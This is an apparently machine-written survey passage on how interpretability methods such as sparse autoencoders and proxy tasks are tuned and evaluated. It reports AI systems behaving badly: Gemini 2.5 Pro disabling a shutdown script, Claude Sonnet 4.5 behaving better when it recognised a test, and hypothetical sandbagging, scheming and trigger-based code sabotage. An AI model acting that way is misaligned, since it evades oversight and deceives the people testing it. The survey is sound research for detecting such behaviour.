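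The criterion can also limit feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The reconstructions are identical, but the three-latent version has fewer active latents on average, so it always scores better on sparsity alone.

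Splitting two features, A and B, into three latents (A alone, B alone, and both together) shortens the description only when A and B are strongly correlated. Sending a yes-or-no latent that is active with probability p takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits, which is its entropy. Suppose that A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%. Two latents then take 2H(0.10), or 0.938 bits, and three take 2H(0.09) + H(0.01), or 0.954 bits, so splitting is worse. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, three latents take only 0.685 bits, so splitting is better.

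An earlier attempt to use such a measure on a language model failed. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. They had hoped to choose the SAE that minimised the total information in the SAE and the data, but this quantity did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low reconstruction error could score better on it than sparser ones with higher error. The team instead read the features and checked the reconstruction error, how many latents were in use and how often. They also used toy models whose true features they knew, and they call these models crucial to their early progress. A leading demonstration of a target-free method was therefore tuned partly with known targets.

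Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only SAEs with equal reconstruction error, so a dense SAE can't win just by reconstructing better. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to explanations in general, looking for the least complex one that is faithful to the model within a threshold. They also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a short and true description of every component. But the user has to set the threshold, and Gauderis and colleagues concede that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. They automate the measurement of complexity by replacing the human interpreter with metrics based on the model's own structure.

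### What the objective assumes

None of these scores specifies a concept, but each rewards parts that have a particular form. The main objection to target-free tuning is that choosing the form means choosing part of the target. An SAE can represent a feature properly only if the feature is a direction, with its strength given by the length of the vector along it, if features combine by addition, and if few are active at once.

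The linear representation hypothesis is the belief that networks represent concepts as directions that add up. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the weak version, that some concepts work this way, but report evidence that the strong version, that all do, is false for some models. They also doubt that sparsity is a good stand-in for interpretability, because optimising for it enough produces features that split or merge in unhelpful ways. They suggest that description length may be a better objective, or that no such measure is sufficient.

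Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a sparse unit still has two meanings. Four features, A to D, are equally likely, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, although there is no superposition. SAEs avoid this particular problem because they minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy, but the example shows that the effect of sparsity depends on the rest of the objective.

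Ayonrinde and colleagues also assume independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. They do so because people can't keep track of the interactions between features, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs. The assumption is based on the limits of human memory and may not hold for networks. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the positions of features relative to one another seem to carry meaning, which an unstructured list of latents leaves out.

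A score may also contain human judgement more directly. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel rated more than 70 million units in 835 image models without specifying what any unit should detect. For each unit, a program has to use example images to work out which of two new images activates the unit strongly. It compares images with a similarity measure that other researchers had aligned with human perception, and Zimmermann and colleagues fitted the measure's one free parameter to human ratings of a few units. The scores agree with people's ratings about as closely as the noise in those ratings allows (a correlation of 0.80, against an estimated ceiling of 0.82). But tuning a method on this score would favour units that look coherent to people, and might discard the unfamiliar concepts that target-free methods are supposed to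 find.

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, which carry out its computations, instead of its activations. This changes the method's assumptions but doesn't remove them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, each input should need as few as possible, and removing any combination of the parts an input doesn't need must leave the output unchanged. These requirements don't depend on features being directions in activation space. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which develops a method of this kind, assumes that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Researchers have so far scaled the approach to a transformer with 28 million parameters, not counting embeddings. *Targeted Recovery*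 reduces the computation by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, so someone must again choose a target.

Defenders can reply that an assumption about form is much weaker than a list of concepts. With the same objective, Bricken and colleagues found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew without specifying any of them beforehand. Researchers can also check the results against evidence that the objective didn't use. The SAE was trained only on activations, not on how they affect the model's output, so those effects provide a separate test.

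The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found passed several checks. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they removed the feature, the model predicted Arabic text less well. No single neuron corresponded to the feature, so someone studying neurons would have missed it. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. These checks make it unlikely that the feature was an artefact of the sparse autoencoder.

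Bricken and colleagues chose their detailed examples partly because they were easy to analyse, and a one-layer model is unusually favourable to linear features, since its activations affect the output almost linearly. Their checks also apply only to features that the SAE found. Researchers can look for signs of what it missed in the reconstruction error. Sharkey and colleagues report that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of this error, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some structure. Researchers can therefore detect that the SAE's assumptions have failed without knowing what is missing. But the size of the error is a poor guide to how much the missing structure matters, because a rare feature that is important for safety may contribute very little to the error.

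## The case for tuning on tasks whose answers can be checked

Researchers can tune an interpretability method by measuring how much its output helps on tasks whose answers they can check. For example, they could give an SAE's latents to someone with a job to do and see whether the job goes better. The SAE's reconstruction error doesn't measure this. Researchers don't need to know in advance which features the method should find, because the results will be worse if it misses a feature that the tasks depend on.

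*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum post about having AI systems do safety research, contains a detailed plan of this kind. Under the plan, AI agents would invent interpretability methods, and developers can train agents to do this only if a program can score the methods. The post counts a method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and does better than methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

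### A reward for helping with unseen tasks

The plan involves three models. M is the model under study. The research agent M₁ writes interpretability methods in the form of code. The execution agent M₂ uses their results to answer questions about M's behaviour, and can also query M a limited number of times. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. M₁, which has seen only a set of training tasks, proposes a method I.
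2. The method processes the weights and activations of M without reference to any task, and stores an interpretation v. This could be a dictionary of features, a set of circuits or something new.
3. M₂ attempts several held-out tasks, which M₁ has never seen, once without v and once with it.
4. A program computes a reward from the gain in accuracy and the saving in computing power. It uses the reward to train M₁, and keeps the best method so far.

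The post writes the overall reward in this general form:

R = Eₜ[ Rₜ( Eₓ[ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

Here t is a task from the collection T, x is one example of that task, and I(x, t, v) is the method's answer for x using v. The inner average, Eₓ, runs over the examples of a task. Rₜ turns the result into a score for that task, and the outer average, Eₜ, runs over the tasks. In the four-step version, Rₜ depends on the difference between M₂'s two attempts.

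M₂ could usually solve the tasks without an interpretation if it used enough computing power, so the reward includes how much computing power the interpretation saves. The reward doesn't count the computing power used in step 2, since one interpretation can serve any number of tasks. A linear probe for a single concept would get little reward, because it helps only with tasks that involve that concept.

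This reward also has settings to choose. Suppose one method raises M₂'s accuracy by 5 percentage points at the same cost, while another halves the cost without changing the accuracy. Their ranking depends on how many points of accuracy a given saving is worth. The author subtracts the cost linearly, but admits that the right formula might need precise tuning and that finding it by trial and error could be too expensive.

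### One task in detail

In one of the post's example tasks, M₂ has to predict how much each solved example in a few-shot prompt contributes to M's accuracy. A few-shot prompt shows a model several such examples before the problem it has to solve. An example's Shapley value measures its contribution as the average improvement in accuracy from adding it, across every order in which the examples could be added.

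Suppose M solves 40% of a set of coding problems with no examples, 60% with example A, 50% with example B and 64% with both. A adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if B is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 17 points. B adds 10 or 4 points, so its value is 7. Two examples require only four measurements, but ten examples have 1,024 subsets, and testing each subset on 100 coding problems would take 102,400 runs of the model. If the stored interpretation indicated which of M's skills each example activates, M₂ might be able to predict the values from a few dozen runs.

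The author sets three conditions for a task. Predicting its answer from behaviour alone must take a lot of work, validating the answer must take little, and interpretability must be able, in principle, to speed up the prediction. The Shapley task can meet the validation condition even though obtaining the right answers takes 102,400 runs. Researchers do these runs only once and can then check any number of methods against the same answers, as long as they guard against overfitting to them.

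Not every task has to meet every condition. Including a task that is easy to predict anyway, or that interpretability can't help with, only slows the search. Researchers can automatically drop tasks they can't validate. The tasks also don't have to be about safety. Other examples in the post are estimating how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt and predicting which of several training samples would improve it most.

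The author expects about 25 tasks to be enough for training, validation and testing, which seems optimistic. The search keeps the method with the highest reward on the validation tasks, so those tasks gradually become part of the tuning, even though M₁ never receives them. Only the test tasks provide an independent check. If researchers set aside five of the 25 for testing and the method helps with all five, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

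Nobody has yet shown that a search of this kind produces better interpretability methods, but a neighbouring field offers encouraging evidence. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods that reduce alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy, and measured their success on safety benchmarks. The best method also made models safer in a separate audit based on longer conversations, and it remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers. So agents that optimise a measurable score can find methods that also work on tests they weren't optimising for. However, the audit and the benchmarks both measured behaviour, whereas an interpretability method has to reveal something about a model that its behaviour doesn't make obvious.

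### What the reward leaves out

Many safety questions have no list of right answers. For example, researchers may want to find inputs that make a model behave badly. When there are many thousands of responses, another language model will usually decide which ones count as bad. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* rules out tuning against such judges, because with enough optimisation the method would learn the judge's biases instead of facts about M. Researchers could tune a method on other tasks and only then use it with a judge, but the author is unsure how much optimisation even this would tolerate.

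The tasks may also fail to exercise the relevant parts of the model. The author compares two safety problems. The first is distinguishing sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, from ordinary failure. The structures that help predict a model's best possible performance probably overlap with those involved in sandbagging, so an interpretation tuned to predict that performance may well help identify sandbagging. The second is detecting that a model is scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal spans a period ten times longer than any input used in tuning, there is no clear reason for the interpretation to represent it efficiently.

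A reader of the post objected that the search might automate research into something other than interpretability, since v doesn't have to make sense to a person. The author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. It would still have to work from the model's weights, and M₂ would have to be able to use v without having been trained on it. Another reader pointed out that somebody would need to check whether a higher score correlates with better human understanding.

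The author gives a 5% chance that the search ends in a full translation of the network into understandable terms. The most likely outcome, at 35%, is a decomposition into new kinds of features or circuits that accounts for much of the network's performance. But the author gives a 25% chance to a collection of task-specific tools that offers people no systematic insight, and 15% to methods that earn the highest reward without looking inside the model at all. That last outcome would show that interpretability wasn't needed for those tasks, but not that the model was safe.

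### Proxy tasks and simple baselines

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from complete reverse engineering and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. A project starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress on the larger problem. A proxy is good if success on it would change their minds about whether they had made progress.

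The team drew this lesson from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but the team couldn't work out what that allowed anyone to do. It learned more from trying to use the SAEs. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

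Its main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to recognising tests and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate then rose to about 8%. The direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but worth checking.

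SAEs worked no better than simple steering in this case, although researchers had put great effort into them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. The researchers also knew which concept they were looking for before they started steering. They had turned to it because the results of a behavioural test were too good, rather than choosing it from a list of possible features. A task can therefore give researchers a target to pursue with ordinary methods.

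The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning, partway through a series of maths problems, that it would be shut down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Searching for a self-preservation circuit would have taken far more work and might have started from a wrong assumption.

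These recommendations depart from Nanda's earlier plan to build on known circuits in small models. The team no longer considers toy models or GPT-2 Small good for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not generalise. Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly says it is about to lie might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people without saying so. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on a proxy could fail to carry over to the real problem, and to replace the proxy when that happens.

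Lindsey's team uses tasks more sparingly, for testing but not for tuning. It explores a question with whatever tools seem promising, and finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful before then. This avoids overfitting to the tasks, but it relies on researchers with good judgement about what to explore, and a program that searches for methods automatically would lack that judgement.

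### The reply from defenders of complete reverse engineering

The mechanistic interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the older goal "ambitious interpretability". Its defenders argue that real safety requires a complete understanding of a model. Success on a proxy task shows that a method found enough for that task, but not how much it missed. The survey therefore recommends the ambitious approach to anyone whose main aim is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term.

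Researchers who take the ambitious approach also need a way to measure progress. Barez and colleagues cite two standards that Gao proposed in 2025. A feature's description should be accurate enough for someone to simulate the feature from it, and a circuit should be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, without loss of performance. Neither standard specifies which features a method should find, so the two camps can agree that tuning doesn't need such a list. They disagree over whether to reward an accurate account of the mechanism or a useful result. The IOI circuit, which kept about half of the logit difference under causal scrubbing, would fall short of Gao's standard for circuits. Gao acknowledges that current tools are far from providing a comprehensive understanding, and according to the survey, the ambitious approach has so far produced results mainly in small, controlled settings.

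Critics also object to planning research around its expected uses. One critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should pursue it. But it believes that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, and that they tend to stay too long with ideas that lead nowhere. It suggests pausing after about two weeks to ask whether an idea is producing anything. The team also says it would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious camp that demonstrably worked on a proxy task.

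There is also serious doubt that anyone could understand a model completely. Models absorb more detail about the world than any person can keep in mind. A researcher could try to understand only the parts relevant to one question, but would then have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The backup and negative name movers in GPT-2 Small show how difficult this is even for one simple task.

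Still, the ambitious camp is right that usefulness on one task is weak evidence of usefulness on others. For example, Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on related but distinct tasks than on the tasks used to derive them. Held-out tasks would at least expose this weakness, if they differ enough from the tuning tasks. A research team that moves from one proxy task to the next may never run such a test.

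### Letting an expert's question supply the target

A target can also come from the person who uses the model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system for experts who know their own field but not how neural networks work. His main example is a family doctor who doubts an AI model's suggested diagnosis and asks for the reason. The system examines the model's internals and reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at the patient's age. The doctor replies that the patient belongs to a group for which this assumption doesn't hold. An AI agent then turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locates the responsible components, compares several ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects.

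Nobody has to list the relevant features before the doctor asks a question. Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps the expert notice when the model is wrong. He contrasts this approach with systems that learn from large amounts of data to answer questions about activations. Developers measure how accurately those systems predict a model's behaviour, which could favour explanations that sound right but don't help anyone catch a mistake. He accepts that his criterion makes his approach somewhat less general.

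This is a research agenda rather than a working system, and another of its examples shows the risk of letting an expert define success. A patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight, and Barez treats jet lag as the more likely diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight is also a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which neither diagnosis covers. If the doctor also overlooked the possibility of a clot, the agent could make the model permanently more likely to suggest jet lag in similar cases, and the system would record a successful correction. To measure how often explanations help doctors catch errors, researchers would need cases where they already know the right diagnosis, so this criterion depends on checkable answers too. Experts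 can also only ask about behaviour they notice.

### What the choice of tasks decides

A task specifies much less than a list of features does. Someone who sets the Shapley task needn't know whether the useful structures inside the model are directions, circuits or something nobody has described. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* describes this as an advantage over description length and the related idea of surprise accounting, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what a simple explanation looks like.

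However, the tasks determine which structures a method is rewarded for finding. Suppose a model sabotages code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, and one prompt in a million does. If the tasks use 100,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them mentions the company. A method would then lose no reward for leaving out the feature responsible. Researchers could add a task about sabotage with prompts that mention many different companies, but only if they already suspected this kind of sabotage.

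Even tasks with clear scores depend on such judgements. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), give the example of automated red teaming, in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the model's behaviour in it. These decisions affect larger judgements, such as whether an experiment is valid. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions. He thinks AI can suggest ways of doing this but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether a question captures the right concern. If he is right, an automated search for methods would leave people with the hardest part of the work.

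This approach moves the choice of target from features to behaviours. That is real progress, because people usually know more about the behaviour they fear than about how a model represents it. A regulator can worry about deception without knowing what a deception feature would look like. Researchers can also hold back some tasks to test whether they chose the others well enough for a method to generalise to a new one. But the same people choose all the tasks, including the held-out ones, and choose only tasks whose answers they can check, so the streetlight objection applies to tasks as much as to circuits. Tests with planted behaviours ease this restriction a little, since only the person who plants a behaviour needs to have thought of it.

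## Reasoning, behaviours, memorised content and superposition as targets

Someone who plants a behaviour in a model can choose a memorised password, a habit such as copying earlier text, or a way of working out an answer in several steps. The approaches differ first over whether one tuning can work for all of these, and whether studying small models reveals what each looks like inside a network. Superposition complicates every case, but because it is a way of storing features, it is more an obstacle to detection than a target.

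### Superposition as an obstacle

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how this kind of storage works. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

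h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, b is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features, however sparse they are. With it, the network can store more.

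The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so the features point in opposite directions. If the input is (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and the output before the ReLU is (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, giving (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The input (0, 0.5) is also recovered exactly. But if both features are active, as in (0.8, 0.5), then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features.

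Whether superposition helps depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability p = 1 − S and both are equally important. Storing them in opposite directions gives an average loss of p²/3. Storing only the first, and always guessing the average value of the second, gives p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1 the losses are 0.003 and 0.031, so superposition is about nine times better. At p = 1 they are 0.333 and 0.083, so it is better to store only one feature. The losses are equal at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt switches of this kind both in their formulas and in networks they trained.

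With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a fully active feature produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. A detector with a threshold of 0.2 therefore reports features that are absent, but raising the threshold to 0.4 makes it miss features that are weakly present.

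A feature can also be missing altogether. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features much rarer, the pentagon collapsed. The other four formed two opposite pairs, and the network stopped storing the rare one, so no detector setting could have found it.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometric shapes were probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. The basic idea of superposition has held up better than the geometry. For example, Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic feature in a one-layer language model that corresponded to no single neuron. The toy model therefore gives a good reason to look for overlapping directions, but researchers cannot learn from it how many features a large model has or how sparse they are, which they need to know to tune a sparse autoencoder.

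### Memorised content

Memorised content is training data that a model can reproduce from its weights. Researchers often test for it by giving the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 32. Most features are shared by many inputs, but Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested, in discussions that Conjecture summarised, that one form of memorisation uses "datapoints as its features". The network would give a memorised passage its own direction instead of representing it through general properties such as topic and grammar. Superposition suits this arrangement because two memorised passages almost never occur together and so hardly interfere.

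Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, tested the idea on the toy model above. They used two dimensions and 10,000 features, each active in one example out of a thousand, and varied the number of training examples. After training on a small set, the directions of the features looked randomly scattered, but the points where the network placed the training examples formed a regular polygon. After training on a large set, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. In between there was no clear pattern, and the error on new data rose before it fell, a phenomenon known as double descent. An investigator who looked only for features in the network trained on a small set would have missed the simple way it arranged its training examples.

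Two outside researchers reproduced the main results. One of them, Adam Jermyn, saw general features appear at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. In his runs, the switch to general features came once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four general features, in place of a fifth. Memorised examples and general features can therefore share a layer, and repeating an example makes it more likely to be memorised. Henighan and colleagues left open whether any of this applies to real models.

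#### Memorising first and generalising later

Small networks trained on modular addition can memorise the training answers first and learn a general solution later. In addition modulo 113, the sum starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it became almost perfect on those too, a delayed generalisation called grokking.

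The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. For inputs a and b, its score for each possible answer c is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The αₖ are weights, and k runs over a few frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main network). For 100 + 50, the right answer c = 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1. A single frequency wouldn't be enough. At k = 14 the wrong answer 45 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's, but at k = 35 its cosine is −0.99. Adding the weighted cosines across frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

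Because they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure the two solutions separately. To measure how well the network does from memory alone, they removed the five frequencies from its output and recorded the loss on the training pairs. To measure how well the general method does by itself, they kept only those frequencies. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400 it built the rotation method and increasingly relied on it, while its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test performance jumped only in the next phase, when weight decay (a pressure towards smaller weights) removed what was left of the memorised solution.

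A researcher watching only the network's results would have missed the change of mechanism for 8,000 epochs. But the measures that revealed it depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found by examining the network after training. They describe the measures as specific to small networks on one task, and think that larger models will need automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task.

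#### Finding memorised text in language models

The separation is less clean in language models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, in sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 64 memorised passages with 64 others. Half of the memorised passages occurred more than five times in the training data, and the other half five times or fewer. For each passage, they estimated, parameter by parameter, how training on it would change the model's prediction of that same passage.

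Training on other data repeatedly weakened the model's memorisation of the frequent passages, mainly in the lower layers, which probably explains why they had to be repeated so often. The rarer passages were much less affected. Memorised content therefore varies as a target, even within a single model.

Eichin and colleagues then switched off attention heads one at a time, in the three layers where their measure suggested a shared mechanism. In the model with 1 billion parameters, removing one head in the first layer left only six of the 64 passages recoverable, while the loss on the other passages rose by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. A researcher who tuned a search for single heads on the smaller models would have concluded that it worked and then missed the memorised text in the larger ones.

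However, the search covered only three layers, so a single important head may exist elsewhere. And if removing a first-layer head stops recall, that head may only be passing on the opening words that trigger the memory, without storing any of it.

Removing individual parameters worked in more of the models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about one in 50,000 of the parameters outside the input embeddings stopped recall, with little effect on other text. Eichin and colleagues found a workable number of parameters to remove for every model size they tested up to 2.8 billion. They had to exclude the embeddings by hand because their score ranked parameters there as the most important for memorisation, but removing these damaged ordinary predictions as much as recall.

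A simpler detector, which used only the model's loss, also did worse on the larger model. A model usually predicts memorised text with unusually low loss, but large models predict ordinary text well too, so low loss is a weaker sign of memorisation in them. After 10,000 training steps, the detector identified memorised passages with 84.4% accuracy in the 1-billion-parameter model and 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding the measurements of how training affected each passage raised these figures to 90.6% and 88.3%. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 128 passages, but the decline is expected.

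Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead used ordinary text to find attention heads that a model could lose without becoming worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL reduced the number of memorised passages that the model reproduced from 5,540 to 473. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Using a different set of texts selected a different group of heads, and removing those also cut recall heavily. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads.

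In the control experiment, removing 729 heads at random cut recall even further, to 330 passages, though it also ruined the model, with a perplexity of 147. Exact recall of 32 tokens is fragile, and disturbing more than half of the heads will probably break it whichever ones they are. The method therefore shows which heads the model doesn't need for ordinary text, but not where the passages are stored.

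Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also identify memorised content by elimination. Curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change destroys exact recall. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over millions of tokens, while directions that many inputs use stay curved.

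Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of a weight matrix from the activations entering it and the gradients coming back to its outputs. They found the main directions in each set, with strengths μⱼ for the activations and λᵢ for the gradients, and gave each pair of directions the curvature λᵢμⱼ. They then kept enough of the highest-curvature pairs to make up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

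In a model with 7 billion parameters, editing three layers in this way reduced exact recall of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, recall fell to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns from labelled examples of memorised text, did about as well on the training passages, at 6.0%, but the model still recalled 60.0% of the quotations. That method had learned to suppress text similar to its examples. The curvature method generalised better because it did not use such examples to choose directions.

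Merullo and colleagues found the directions with an objective that doesn't specify a target, but they still used labels to choose which layers to edit. They tried various combinations of layers and checked which ones suppressed passages they knew to be memorised. They hope that a better understanding will make this unnecessary.

The curvature results fit Olah's suggestion quite well, since each passage appears to depend on directions that few other inputs use. But nobody has found the toy model's neat polygons in a language model. Only the broad idea has carried over, that memorised content is specific to single examples and that a method looking for what many inputs share will treat that content as noise.

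### Behaviours that leave a recognisable pattern

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, are the most successful example of a target that researchers found in small models and then recognised in large ones. Their attention pattern appears when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens, and switching off such a head should make the model worse at predicting the second copy.

Conjecture reports that Anthropic's researchers saw a consistent drop in the loss, called the induction bump, at the stage of training when models acquire induction heads. Olah suspects that seemingly smooth learning curves may consist of many such bumps, each from a different circuit. If so, researchers could notice that a model had learned something new before they knew what it was, and then look inside the model for the cause.

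Nanda found the attention pattern wherever he searched for it, but the claim that these heads produce most of a model's ability to learn from its context has less support in larger models. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who proposed this in 2022, had strong evidence for small attention-only models from experiments that changed or removed the heads, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. A detector tuned on a two-layer model can therefore find the heads in a large one, but researchers have to establish again how much of the behaviour the heads account for.

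Induction can also be mistaken for memorisation, because both produce exact copies, whether from the model's context or from its weights. Eichin and colleagues excluded training passages with repeated parts, which a model might complete without having memorised them. A detector of memorised text built without this filter would probably classify some copying by induction heads as memorisation.

Induction is also an unusually favourable case because it is so useful for predicting text that even a two-layer model learns it, and because it can be tested on meaningless tokens. Many behaviours that safety researchers care about have neither advantage. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, and no two-layer transformer has enough knowledge of the world to do anything comparable. For behaviours like this, small models can help check that a tool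 works, but they can't show what the mechanism looks like.

### Reasoning

To detect reasoning, a method must find intermediate results that appear in neither the question nor the answer, and show that the model uses them. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with attribution graphs. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more interpretable approximation made of sparse features and traced which features contributed to which others when the model produced a particular token.

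The researchers gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas, which the prompt didn't mention, and these led to features that promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for two separate steps. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine reasoning with a remembered association. A test for only one of these would have missed the other. The researchers reported gaining satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a low yield for an automated search.

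#### Rotation in larger models

Small models offer a partial comparison for arithmetic, and they learn other methods besides rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different circuits for the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. There was little reason to expect them in a language model, and Nanda guessed that the rotation method would not turn up in other problems.

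It did turn up, in a modified form. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so a number's position on the circle of 10, for example, gives its last digit. In GPT-J, the model the paper examined most closely, attention heads carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

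Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They inserted either the model's real activations for the right number or the fitted helix into a run with the wrong first number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct sum. The real activations raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions (principal component analysis) by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition.

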